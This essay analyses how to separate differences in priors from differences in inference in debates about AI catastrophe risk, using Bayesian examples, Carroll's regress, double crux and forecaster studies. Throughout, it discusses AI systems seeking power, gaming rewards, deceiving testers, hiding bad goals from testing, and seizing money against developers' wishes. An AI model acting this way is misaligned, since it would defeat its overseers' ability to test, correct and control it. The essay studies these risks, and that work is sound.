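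Soares and Carlsmith differ most on premises 3 and 5, where Soares's credence is more than twice Carlsmith's. On the others it is at most about one and a half times as high. If Soares adopted Carlsmith's 40% for premises 3 and 5 and kept his other credences, his 69% would fall to 13%. They would therefore get further by discussing how hard it is to prevent power-seeking, and whether people could still stop it after it first caused great damage, than by discussing all six premises equally. The overall estimates of 5% and 69% don't show where the two disagree, so it helps to ask both sides for conditional credences.

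### From "power is useful" to "AI systems will seek power"

A disagreement can also come down to a single inference. The fourth step of the standard argument relies on what writers on AI risk call *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that this is enough to make AI systems seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

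1. Power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The case for catastrophe needs claim 3, but the usual reasoning supports only claim 1. Thorstad uses himself as a counterexample. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Something can be useful for each goal considered alone, but an agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one of them.

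Ana could reply that her argument implicitly assumes AI systems won't share these scruples. Thorstad answers that she needs a very strong version of this premise. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would have the wrong goals but would not threaten humanity. A dangerous system would have to care so little about disempowering people, or so much about something else, that it was willing to disempower them to achieve its goals.

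Thorstad doesn't think that known failures come close to this. Developers rewarded one AI system for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad notes that many such examples involve very simple systems, and he expects language models to understand instructions too well to make mistakes like these. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

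This last piece of evidence is weak. It shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but a system that was hiding bad goals would have given the same answer, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Thorstad himself remarks that a system with the goal of disempowering people would be unlikely to say so. His point about the known failures is stronger, although those failures can't show how a much more capable system would behave.

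Carlsmith defends the inference, but only as a claim about what to expect "by default". He agrees that it is an empirical claim and that someone could in principle build a system that pursued bad objectives without seeking power. He imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and wrongly sends power to only one of two towns. The system might never consider hacking into more computers or resisting correction. But it understands that such plans would work, so its planning would have to pass over them every time, and he doubts that this would be easy to arrange. He also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained AI systems to play hide-and-seek. The systems received no reward for seizing and locking the blocks and ramps around them, but they learned to do so because controlling these objects helped them win.

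Carlsmith answers the objection that most people don't seem to seek much power by saying that getting it usually takes too much effort. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. For a sufficiently capable AI system, a great deal of power might be as easy to get as the cheque. However, picking up a cheque harms nobody, and Thorstad's example of robbing a bank shows that many people won't take power when doing so harms others. Which example is the better guide to AI systems depends on whether training gives them anything like a scruple. Carlsmith thinks it might, since developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they notice, and he names this step as one of the places where his abstract reasoning is most likely to mislead.

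Some researchers have tried to make the inference rigorous. A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues is meant to show that, in a certain sense, most objectives an AI system could have would favour keeping its options open. Thorstad argues that this theorem does not establish claim 3 either.

Suppose Ana and Ben both accept that power would be useful to AI systems, and agree that the rest of the argument has a 25% chance of holding. Ana thinks it 80% likely that such systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale, so she gives the argument's conclusion a probability of 20%. Ben has read Thorstad and thinks it only 4% likely, so he gives the conclusion 1%. They disagree only about how likely AI systems are to seek power on that scale, given that it would be useful to them.

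Ben still needs a reason for his 4%. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, which is different from showing that it won't happen. If Ben has no separate evidence that AI systems won't seek power, rejecting the inference only returns him to the credence in power-seeking he had before he heard the argument, which may have been much higher than 4%.

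## Why the two kinds are hard to separate

Ben's 4% in the last example could be described as a different prior or a different reasoning step. He rejects the step from "power would be useful to AI systems" to "they will seek it on a catastrophic scale", so he and Ana disagree about an inference. But the 4% is also a belief about how AI systems behave, and he may have held it for years.

### Turning a step into a premise

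Anyone can rewrite a step from P to Q by adding the premise "if P, then Q". The argument becomes valid, and someone who rejected the step now rejects a premise instead. In Ben's case, the new premise is "if power would be useful to AI systems, they will seek it on a catastrophic scale", and he and Ana can look for evidence about it as they would for any other claim. If this always worked, every disagreement about how to reason would be a disagreement about what to believe.

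Some philosophers have assumed that the two kinds can be separated, at least in principle. *Reasoning and Presuppositions* (Pavese, 2021) quotes the logician Gottlob Frege, who admitted that nobody can prove everything but wanted every unproved assumption in a proof to be stated openly.

The mathematician and children's author Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), showed why this can't go on for ever. The Tortoise gives Achilles a small piece of geometry to write in his notebook:

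- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows, so Achilles asks it to accept C: if A and B are true, Z is true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, because it hasn't yet granted D: if A, B and C are true, Z is true. Achilles adds D, and then has to add E. Months later he is still writing. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

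The Tortoise grants every premise that Achilles offers but never draws the conclusion. Achilles can't fix this by adding another premise, because that only gives the Tortoise another thing to believe.

Philosophers don't agree on what else the story teaches. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in the essay collection *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that no solution has won acceptance in over 120 years. Besson (2019), in *Logical Expressivism and Carroll's Regress*, remarks that there are as many interpretations as interpreters. In her earlier guide, *Norms, reasons and reasoning*, she argues that the regress shows nothing substantive about how people use logical principles without added contentious assumptions.

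Pavese's own explanation uses a machine that dispenses balls. Someone puts a ball in at the top, and the angle of the chute affects where it comes out and how fast, although nobody puts the angle in. She thinks premises are like the ball, and the reasoner's view that they support the conclusion is like the angle. Achilles can turn that view into a premise whenever the Tortoise challenges it, but the longer argument then relies on a new view of the same kind.

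Accepting premises is still different from drawing a conclusion from them, and people can in principle disagree only about the inference. Suppose Ben says his prior odds were 1:99 and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 25, but he keeps his probability at 1%. Ana could ask him to accept that these figures give odds of 25:99, or about 20%. If he agreed and still stayed at 1%, he would be behaving like the Tortoise, and no fact about AI would resolve the disagreement.

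Hardly anyone who disagrees about AI risk is like that. Carroll's C is a truth of logic, but the conditional Ana and Ben disagree about could easily be false, and evidence about AI systems bears on it. So most disagreements about a step in the case for AI risk are also disagreements about a belief, though not about the prior for a catastrophe.

They need to be careful about what "if" means, though. In textbook logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. Suppose both think it only 10% likely that AI will become far more capable than humans this century. Ana thinks AI that capable would be 80% likely to seek power on a catastrophic scale, and Ben thinks it would be 4% likely. On the textbook reading, Ana's credence in "if AI becomes that capable, it will seek power on that scale" is 98%, and Ben's is 90.4%. Both figures consist mostly of the 90% chance that AI doesn't become that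 capable this century, so Ana and Ben would appear to agree about the step that divides them. They should instead ask each other how likely Q is, supposing P is true.

### When a background belief reverses the evidence

Suppose a laboratory reports that it has caught one of its AI models deceiving the people who test it. Ana becomes more worried about a catastrophe and Ben becomes less worried. Their reasoning may be identical, even though they seem to reason differently about the same evidence.

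Call the report E and an AI catastrophe H. Let A be the claim that testing catches most failures. A is an *auxiliary belief*, a belief about a side question that decides what a piece of evidence means for the main question. For simplicity, suppose A and H are independent, so that knowing whether testing works would not change anyone's credence in a catastrophe. Ana and Ben agree on how probable the report is in each of four situations:

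| | Catastrophe (H) | No catastrophe (not H) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing catches most failures (A) | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Testing doesn't catch most failures (not A) | 60% | 20% | 3 |

The reason for these figures is that a report like this means different things depending on how well testing works. If testing works well, the report shows a laboratory finding a problem in time, which is more common in worlds that avoid a catastrophe. If testing works badly, it has probably missed many other failures like the one it caught.

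Ben is 90% confident in A, and Ana is 10% confident. Each of them averages the two rows, weighted by that confidence:

Ben: P(E given H) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24
Ben: P(E given not H) = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.38

Ana: P(E given H) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56
Ana: P(E given not H) = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.22

Ben's likelihood ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 0.63, and Ana's is 0.56 ÷ 0.22, or about 2.5. The report therefore lowers Ben's estimate from 1% to 0.6% and raises Ana's from 20% to 39%. Her odds go from about 25 times his to about 100 times his. Someone with a credence of two thirds in A would get a ratio of exactly 1 and wouldn't change their estimate.

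If a friend asked Ana and Ben for the likelihood ratio of the report, they would give different answers, and the friend would conclude that they disagree about an inference. But if the friend asked them to assume first that testing works and then that it doesn't, both would answer 0.5 and then 3, and the friend would conclude that they disagree only about testing. The same may be true of the earlier example of an AI model that finds security holes, where the underlying disagreement could be about whether defenders can fix holes faster than attackers can use them.

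The report does little to settle the side question. It raises Ben's credence in A from 90% to about 95%, and Ana's from 10% to 12.5%.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because good testing should make a catastrophe less likely. Without that assumption, Ben's trust in testing would lower both his prior and his likelihood ratio. Part of the gap between him and Ana would then look like a difference in priors and part like a difference in inference, even though one belief produced both.

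Psychologists use the term *belief polarization* for cases in which two people with opposing views see the same data and each becomes surer of their own view. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that this can be rational, though many have treated it as plainly irrational. In one of their examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they reach opposite conclusions about who is the stronger player.

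Jern and colleagues also work out when the same data can move two people in opposite directions, even though they agree on how the factors in a situation affect each other and differ only in their starting credences. If the factors on which their credences differ affect the data only through the main hypothesis, both people must move in the same direction. They can move apart if another factor affects the data by a separate route, as the quality of testing does in Ana and Ben's case. To check that this didn't depend on carefully chosen numbers, Jern and colleagues simulated three such arrangements with random probabilities. Between about 5% and 12% of the trials produced divergence, so it is uncommon but not extremely rare.

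Jern and colleagues discuss an older experiment that closely resembles the example of the caught model. In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same account of a real breakdown that had been safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and the opponents more certain that it is unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns and taken the containment as a sign that the plant was safe, while opponents may have taken any breakdown as a sign of danger. They claim only that this explanation is possible, since the experiment didn't establish what people had assumed.

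Jern and colleagues controlled the assumptions in their own experiment by showing 417 people a chart of how common four invented diseases were. They asked which of two classes of disease a patient probably had, then gave two conflicting test results. For one group, the first result pointed to a common disease in the class they already favoured, and the second to a rare disease in the other class. A Bayesian would dismiss the second result as a probable error and become surer of their first answer. When the researchers also asked which result was more likely to be accurate, 43% of this group became surer, compared with 22% of a control group whose results named only the two classes. When they didn't ask this, the most common response in the group was to become less sure.

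People's background beliefs therefore do affect which way their views move, roughly as the theory predicts, but many people don't fit the theory. Ana and Ben could both be reasoning well, but it doesn't follow that they are. *Rational Irrationality* extends the approach to beliefs about climate change, and finds that fitting such models to experimental data can help identify what makes people's views diverge.

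Auxiliary beliefs cannot justify every response to evidence. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* points out that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present credence must equal the average of the credences she rationally expects to have later, weighted by their probabilities. Before the laboratory says anything, Ana should think a report of this kind about 29% likely. If the report would raise her credence from 20% to 39%, its absence must lower her credence to about 12% to keep the average at 20%. If she would instead take silence as a sign that models have learned to hide their deception, and become more worried either way, no view about testing makes that consistent. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* argues that real people often do change their minds in predictable directions, for example as they sort themselves into political camps. It defends them by rejecting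 the standard assumptions, so its defence is not available to someone who relies on Bayes' rule as Ana does here.

### Trust in long arguments

Some people give little weight to long theoretical arguments on any subject, an attitude that is especially hard to classify. The sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, for example, tended to discount arguments with many steps.

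The source of the disagreement could be a background belief about how often persuasive arguments have false conclusions. Suppose Ana and Ben have read the same case for AI risk. They agree that if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, there is an 80% chance that someone would have written a case this persuasive. If AI isn't going to cause one, Ana puts that chance at 8% and Ben at 40%, because he has seen clever people argue well for all sorts of things. Ana's likelihood ratio is therefore 10 and Ben's is 2. They disagree about a matter of fact, and they could study old predictions to see whose figure is closer.

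But Ben's distrust of long arguments could also be a rule of inference. He applies it before he knows what an argument is about, and uses it to decide how much the argument should change his mind. "Long arguments are often wrong" is a claim that can be true or false, but "don't change your mind much because of a long argument" is an instruction. Besson relies on a similar distinction when she says that Carroll's conditional is not a rule in the philosopher's sense, because it isn't about how to reason. And to talk Ben out of his distrust, Ana would need an argument about which past predictions were comparable and how they turned out. That argument would probably be long, so Ben would discount it too.

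Distrust of long arguments is probably, in most people, a belief that has become a habit. If Ben would trust such arguments more after seeing that they had a good track record, Ana can treat his distrust as a belief. If no track record could change his mind, it works as a rule, even if he describes it as a lesson from experience.

Some distrust is reasonable, because an argument can be sound even though a particular reader has no good grounds for accepting it. Pavese's example is the inference from "x, y, z and n are whole numbers and n is greater than 2" to "xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ". If the numbers are positive, the conclusion follows by Fermat's Last Theorem. But someone who had never heard of the theorem, and had no other reason to think the conclusion follows, would not be justified in drawing it. Likewise, a reader who can't check a step in the case for AI risk may be right not to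 accept it, even if the step is correct.

Mistakes also accumulate. If an argument has 20 steps and each has an independent 5% chance of containing an unnoticed error, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An engineer may discover a wrong calculation when the bridge sags, but nobody can correct an argument about an unprecedented catastrophe that way.

However, distrust of this kind doesn't justify a very low estimate. If the argument fails, Ben should go back to his prior, not to zero. Suppose his prior is 1%, the argument would justify 50% if it were sound, and he thinks there is a 36% chance that it is:

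0.36 × 50% + 0.64 × 1% ≈ 19%

Ben thinks the argument is probably unsound, but his estimate still ends up close to Ana's. To stay at 2%, he would have to give the argument only about a 2% chance of being sound, and he would need a stronger reason for that than the argument's length.

Length is also a poor guide to reliability. Mathematicians trust very long proofs because other people can check each step. The trouble with arguments about AI is that many of their steps are hard to check. The same argument can also be stated at different lengths, as Carlsmith did with six premises and with three. Soares showed that the case for expecting humanity to survive has several steps too, so if Ben distrusts long arguments, he should also distrust that one.

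### One number, many sources

Even when the difference between a prior and an inference is perfectly clear, a single stated credence doesn't show which of them produced it. Someone who says 50% has posterior odds of 1:1, and many combinations of prior and likelihood ratio give that result:

| Prior | Likelihood ratio of the argument | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 50% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% |
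| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 1/9 | 50% |

This is an *identification problem*, which means that several explanations fit the data equally well. Bayes' rule gives one equation with two unknowns, the person's prior and how strong they find the argument. Someone who started at 10% and was moved to 50% by the argument would give the same survey answer as someone who started at 50% and found it worthless. Their answers would differ only if someone discovered a fatal mistake in the argument, because the first person would then go back to 10% while the second stayed at 50%.

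Asking people for their priors as well helps only partly. Ana may not remember what she thought before she first read about AI, and her current views may strongly influence her guess. Even if her prior were accurate, we could work out her likelihood ratio but not her reason for it. Her ratio of 2.5 for the caught model came from a low opinion of testing, but someone with no opinion of testing could give the same figure because he expects laboratories to catch deceptive models 2.5 times as often in worlds heading for a catastrophe as in other worlds.

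## Tests for telling the two apart

Ana and Ben can't tell where their disagreement comes from if each gives only one credence, so each needs to give at least one more. They can compare their credences before and after hearing an argument, with and without assuming a premise, or on another topic that calls for the same reasoning.

### Comparing credences before and after an argument

The most direct test is to write down a credence, read an argument and write down a credence again. Dividing the new odds by the old ones gives the likelihood ratio:

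likelihood ratio = odds afterwards ÷ odds before

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all read an argument that AI systems could learn to hide bad goals from the people who test them.

| | Before | After | Change in percentage points | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 40% | 20 | 2.7 |
| Ben | 1% | 2.6% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Carla | 20% | 20% | 0 | 1 |

Ben found the article as strong as Ana did, apart from rounding, so they differ in their priors. Carla started with the same prior as Ana but gave the article no weight, so she rejects a step that Ana accepts. Someone who looked only at percentage points would wrongly conclude that only Ana found the article persuasive.

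Carla's ratio of 1 could also mean that she read the same argument last year, so her 20% already includes it. Ana can check by asking what probability Carla would give if someone found a fatal flaw in the argument. If Carla would drop to 10%, she had already accepted the argument.

The backwards version also works on the whole case for AI risk, which most people who argue about the subject have already heard. Suppose Ana would fall from 20% to 5% if the case turned out to be worthless, and Ben would stay at 1%. The case then multiplies Ana's odds by 4.75 and Ben's by 1. Without it, her odds would still be 5.2 times his. Multiplying 4.75 by 5.2 gives the full gap of about 25 times between their current odds, so about half of the gap in log-odds comes from their priors and half from the weight they give the case. However, Ana's 5% is a guess, like any attempt to recover an old prior.

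Rounding causes trouble when credences are low. If Ben says "1%" for anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, a later answer of 2.6% could mean his odds rose by a factor of anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3. He should give his answers as odds, such as 1 in 80 or 1 in 150.

### Granting a premise

Ana can also ask Ben whether he would accept the conclusion if a premise were true. In the earlier example, Ana thought AI systems were 80% likely to seek power on a catastrophic scale and Ben thought they were 4% likely to, but both gave the rest of the argument a 25% chance.

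If Ana asks Ben to suppose that power would be useful to AI systems, he stays at 1%, because he already believed that. If she asks him to suppose that they would seek it on a catastrophic scale, he goes to 25%, and so does she. Their whole disagreement is therefore about how likely the second claim is given the first. If Ben had gone only to 2%, Ana would have known to look at later steps in the argument, perhaps at whether people could stop such systems.

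People often answer this kind of question badly. Ben may reply "but they wouldn't", which disputes the premise instead of saying what follows from it. Or he may assume more than Ana intended. If he pictures a world in which researchers discovered the power-seeking early and prepared for it, his credence in a catastrophe will stay low even though he accepts the inference. Ana can prevent this by asking him to suppose that the systems would seek power and that nobody has found out yet.

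She also has to avoid asking Ben to suppose the step they disagree about. If she asks him to suppose that AI systems would seek power and that nobody could stop them, he will probably accept the conclusion, but only because the supposition includes that step.

### Asking for a credence at each step

For a longer argument, Ana and Ben can each give a probability for every step, assuming all the earlier steps are true. Dividing her probability by his at each step shows where they disagree. For Soares and Carlsmith, two of the six premises account for nearly two thirds of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

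Ana and Ben might also give similar figures for every step and still reach very different estimates of the risk. Their disagreement then comes from something outside the argument. Ben may distrust the argument as a whole and stay near his prior, or Ana may be counting other routes to a catastrophe.

People who aren't statisticians can manage these questions with a little help. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about human extinction from AI by 2100. They explained the method for about ten minutes, then asked each person for an overall estimate. The interviewee then named an event that was at least 10% likely by some date, such as 2030, and that would raise the estimate a lot. The interviewee gave a new estimate assuming the event had happened, then did the same for later dates.

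McCaslin and colleagues remark that they should also have asked in these interviews how likely each event was. That extra answer makes it possible to check whether someone's credences fit together, because they have to satisfy

P(H) = P(C) × P(H given C) + P(not C) × P(H given not C)

where H is the catastrophe and C is the event. Someone who gives 10% for H overall, 50% for C and 30% for H if C happens has made a mistake, since C alone already contributes 15%. It would be a waste of an evening for Ana to argue with a figure that Ben would withdraw as soon as he did the sum.

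Small differences between two people's conditional credences may not reflect real disagreement. In later parts of the same study, forecasters gave some answers in under a minute. The researchers also call the task unusually difficult because it combined low probabilities, distant dates and suppositions.

### Restating the case and changing the subject

Some apparent disagreements about a step are misunderstandings. To find these, Ben can explain Ana's case in his own words until she agrees that he has it right. He might first say that AI systems will pursue only one goal and crush everything in its way. Ana may answer that she never thought so, and that she expects systems with many goals, a few of them bad. In that case, Ben's objection to single-minded machines doesn't apply to her argument.

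If Ana accepts Ben's restatement of her case and he still says 1%, they have ruled out a misunderstanding, but they don't yet know whether they disagree about a prior or a reasoning step. Restating the case often helps with that too, because Ben will notice where he has to add something to make it work, and these additions are usually Ana's implicit premises. She can then ask for his credence in each. The main danger is that someone with a good memory can repeat an argument fluently without understanding it. Ana may also reject any version that makes her case sound weak.

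Another test is to apply the same form of inference to a different topic. Suppose Ben reasons that no technology has ever destroyed civilisation, so AI probably won't either. Ana could ask whether he would trust a planned dam ten times higher than any before it in a valley where no dam has ever failed. If Ben says the valley's record is good enough, he relies on a general rule about records, which Ana can challenge. If he would want to see the engineers' calculations first, he must instead believe that AI resembles earlier technologies more than the new dam resembles the old ones, which is a background belief about AI.

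No two topics match exactly. Ben may treat the dam differently because he knows something about dams, or because he can see what Ana is trying to show. She might try to remove such beliefs by using letters, as in "No K has ever caused D, so the next K won't." But hardly anyone can judge that inference, because its strength depends on what K and D are. Replacing the content with letters works for logic, where a valid form is valid on every subject. For the probable inferences in the AI debate, several parallel cases are better evidence than one, particularly if Ben chooses some of them.

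### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed a technique called *double crux*. Two people who disagree about a claim, A, look for another claim, B, that they also disagree about, where either person would change their mind about A if they changed their mind about B. In the strict form, both accept that A is true if B is true and false if B is false.

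Ben lists findings that would make him much more worried about AI, and Ana lists findings that would make her much less worried. They then look for a claim that appears on both lists. If both lists include how well testing catches dangerous behaviour, for example, they discuss testing instead of the catastrophe. If they get stuck, they look for a crux in their disagreement about testing.

Duncan Sabien's essay *Double Crux* rightly claims that finding B is progress, even before anyone settles whether B is true. If Ana and Ben agree on what follows from B and from its opposite, they share that reasoning step and differ only in their credence in B. Their disagreement about B may itself come from different beliefs or different reasoning steps.

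Ana and Ben can also learn something if they fail to find a shared crux. If Ben's crux is how well testing works, and Ana would stay at 20% however well it worked, they disagree about what good testing implies, so they should discuss that inference. If Ben can't name anything that would change his mind, he may be stubborn, or his view may rest on hundreds of small clues, none of which matters much alone, as is typical of a background belief.

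People can easily be wrong about their own cruxes. Ben may sincerely say that his estimate depends on testing, then see excellent evidence that testing fails and stay at 1%. He and Ana may also settle on a question because it is easy to look up, even though the answer would change neither estimate much. CFAR described the core idea as fairly settled but the method as still in flux, and a later handbook version, Sabien's *Double Crux*, is labeled "Preliminary/tentative". The logic is sound, but these descriptions are not evidence that the technique works on people.

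### How to score a crux

Few claims about AI are cruxes in the strict sense, but learning whether one is true would usually change a person's credence somewhat, so it helps to measure by how much. McCaslin and colleagues use two measures. The *value of information* is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change her credence. The *value of discrimination* is how much of the disagreement between two people the answer should remove.

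Both measures use a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new credence p is from an old credence q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is:

P(C) × D(P(H given C), P(H)) + P(not C) × D(P(H given not C), P(H))

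Let C be the event that by 2030 an AI system takes control of a large sum of money against its developers' wishes, and they need more than a month to stop it. Ana thinks C is 25% likely. If it happens, she will go to 50%, and if it doesn't, she will drop to 10%. With logarithms to base 10, her value of information is

0.25 × 0.097 + 0.75 × 0.016 = 0.036

This number is hard to interpret alone, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the highest value any question could have for her, which is the value of being told whether the catastrophe will happen. For a credence of 20%, that maximum is 0.217, so this question's value to her is about 17% of the maximum.

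Ben gives C a probability of 10%. He would go to 5.5% if it happened and to 0.5% if it didn't. His value of information is only 0.0028, about a thirteenth of Ana's, but that is 11% of his maximum, which is also much smaller than hers. Dividing by the maximum matters because someone who is nearly certain can't expect to learn much. Ben is at 1%, so he should think there is at most a 5% chance that he will ever see evidence that takes him to Ana's 20%.

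For the value of discrimination, McCaslin and colleagues ask how much each person would gain by adopting the other's credence if the other were right. They don't know who is right, so they count both. For a yes-or-no question, the sum of the two divergences simplifies to the gap in credence multiplied by the gap in log-odds:

| | Ana | Ben | Gap in credence | Gap in log-odds | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
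| Now | 20% | 1% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.265 |
| If C happens | 50% | 5.5% | 0.445 | 1.24 | 0.550 |
| If C doesn't happen | 10% | 0.5% | 0.095 | 1.34 | 0.128 |

Ana and Ben also disagree about how likely C is, so the method uses the geometric mean of their odds, which corresponds to a probability of about 16%. Their expected disagreement is then 0.16 × 0.550 + 0.84 × 0.128 = 0.196. Subtracting this from their present disagreement of 0.265 gives a value of discrimination of 0.069, a reduction of 26%.

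C looks like a weaker crux in log-odds than it does by its score, because the log-odds gap barely changes whether or not C happens. The expected disagreement falls mainly because C probably won't happen, and both will then have low credences that are close together in percentage points. Ana's odds will still be about 22 times Ben's. Anyone who wants to know why they disagree, and not just how far apart their figures will be, should look at the log-odds gaps as well as the score.

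With a perfect double crux, both gaps would disappear. Suppose Ana and Ben agreed that some event would put the risk at 30%, and that its absence would put it at 0.5%. Ana must then think the event is about 66% likely, and Ben 1.7%. The value of discrimination is 100% of their disagreement, because they disagree only about how likely that event is.

The value can also be negative, meaning that two people expect the answer to drive them further apart. The report of a deceptive model caught in testing is an example. With the earlier figures, Ana and Ben's expected disagreement rises from 0.265 to 0.332. Such a question is useless for bringing them together, but it is a good sign that an auxiliary belief divides them, so there is good reason to ask about testing.

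### How economists separate the sources

Economists have studied a similar problem with much better data. Professional forecasters of growth and inflation regularly disagree, and they repeatedly publish new forecasts for the same year until the actual figure is released.

Patton and Timmermann's *Why do forecasters disagree* (2010) used forecasts of American GDP growth and inflation from 1991 to 2008. Each month the firm Consensus Economics asked an average of 26 private-sector forecasters about the current calendar year and the next, so each target year had 24 rounds of forecasts, from two years ahead to one month ahead.

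Their design relies on the fact that current information is less useful for predicting the more distant future. A forecaster with better information about this month's economy has an advantage in predicting next month, but hardly any in predicting the year after next. If forecasters disagreed mainly because they had different information, they would nearly agree about the distant future, because they would all expect the economy to return to the same long-run average. They would disagree most about the distant future if they had different beliefs about that average.

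Forecasters disagreed most at long range. The standard deviation of the growth forecasts was 0.42 percentage points at 24 months, 0.38 at 12 months and 0.07 at one month. For inflation, it was 0.44, 0.32 and 0.08. Forecasters also tended to stay relatively optimistic or pessimistic from year to year. Among forecasts more than a year ahead, a forecaster in the most optimistic third on growth had a 66% chance of being there again the following year, compared with 33% by chance.

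Patton and Timmermann then fitted a model in which each forecast is a weighted average of the forecaster's own long-run figure and a prediction from current data. Giving every forecaster the same current information hardly changed the fit, but giving them all the same long-run figure made the model fit the growth forecasts badly except at the shortest horizons. They concluded that forecasters disagree because they have different "priors or models", not different information.

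The evidence for different long-run beliefs is strong for growth and weaker for inflation, where the result barely passes the usual 5% threshold and the model fails an overall test of fit. Forecasters disagreed more about inflation in the last few months than the model could explain. The estimates of how much their information differed are also very imprecise. It is therefore safer to say that the model doesn't need differences in information than to say that forecasters had the same information.

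Robin Hanson, in *Disagreement Is Far*, accuses Patton and Timmermann of speaking sloppily. He accepts that recent news about the economy can't explain much of the disagreement, but says forecasters may also have different "far" information, meaning big-picture knowledge that leads someone to prefer one model of the economy to another. This criticism is fair, because Patton and Timmermann themselves mention that two forecasters could have different long-run figures because they used data from different periods, and most people would call that a difference in information. Ben's twenty years at the firm with the old accounting software gave him "far" information too.

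The phrase "priors or models" also leaves open whether forecasters started from different beliefs or drew different inferences from the news, because a forecaster's model determines what she infers.

Lahiri and Sheng (2008), in *Evolution of forecast disagreement in a Bayesian learning model*, split disagreement about GDP growth into three parts: different priors, different weights on those priors and different interpretations of news. They had no direct measure of the news, so they inferred it from the forecasts. They found that forecasters rely mainly on their priors at long range. As the period being forecast approaches, forecasters give more weight to news and disagree less.

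Manzan (2010), in *Differential Interpretation in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, works with revisions, much as Ana did with Carla. In his model, a forecaster who sees a newly published figure changes her forecast by

revision = weight × (published figure − prior forecast − bias)

A forecaster's weight is how much she trusts the news compared with her prior. Her bias is how far she thinks the published figure overstates what is coming. Her prior forecast is public, so only the weight and the bias are unknown. An economist can't work out both from one revision, but can do so over many quarters by plotting her revisions against the surprises that caused them. The slope of the line gives her weight, and its height gives her bias.

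An older test by Kandel and Pearson flags only pairs of forecasters who move apart or swap places after the same news. Manzan shows that it can miss pairs who interpret the news differently. Suppose one forecaster expects growth of 3%, another expects 1%, and the published figure is 2%. Both weight the figure and their own forecast equally. If neither sees any bias in the figure, they move to 2.5% and 1.5%. But if the optimist thinks it is half a point too low and the pessimist thinks it is half a point too high, they move to 2.75% and 1.25%. The older test doesn't flag this pair, because their forecasts still moved closer together.

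Manzan applied his method to six economic variables from 1982 to 2007, using about 20 regular participants in a survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs. For most variables, he could reject the hypothesis that all forecasters had the same bias or gave news the same weight when the target was at least one quarter away. At three quarters away, the weight on news typically ranged from 30% to 70%. Forecasters therefore differ in how they draw inferences as well as in their priors.

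For several variables, optimistic forecasters also tended to think the news was too gloomy, and pessimistic ones tended to think it was too cheerful. Prior and interpretation may therefore have a common source, as they did when Ben's trust in testing affected both. This evidence calls for some caution because Manzan counts only the latest published value of a variable as news and has to correct indirectly for everything else forecasters read. A forecaster who exaggerates to get publicity would also appear to interpret the news strangely.

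A later study, *Heterogeneity, Inattention, and Bayesian Updates*, adds inattention as a third source of disagreement, alongside different priors and different models. Some forecasters don't update when news comes out. Carla may have kept her 20% because she only skimmed the article.

### What is missing for AI risk

These methods require the same people to forecast the same event repeatedly as its date approaches. In surveys about AI, people usually give forecasts for several dates on a single occasion instead. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asked about catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, which are three separate events. The experts' median was 0.2 percentage points above the superforecasters' for 2030 and 2.6 points above it for 2100, which looks like the economists' pattern of growing disagreement. But the odds differed by a factor of about 3 for 2030 and about 2 for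 2100, so the pattern disappears on an odds scale, which suits low probabilities better.

The methods also need many known outcomes. Patton and Timmermann had 18 target years and could use the size of past errors to fit their model. Manzan could compare forecasters' accuracy, and found that those with a small bias and a large weight on news were more accurate for every variable except consumer prices. An AI catastrophe would happen at most once, and probably nobody would be able to score the forecasts afterwards.

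The debate about AI also has no equivalent of the official growth figure, which is published on schedule and which every forecaster accepts as relevant. Ana and Ben may disagree about whether an incident is evidence about the risk at all. Better data might not bring them to agree either. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, two people who are uncertain how to interpret signals may never agree, even if they see the same endless series of them.

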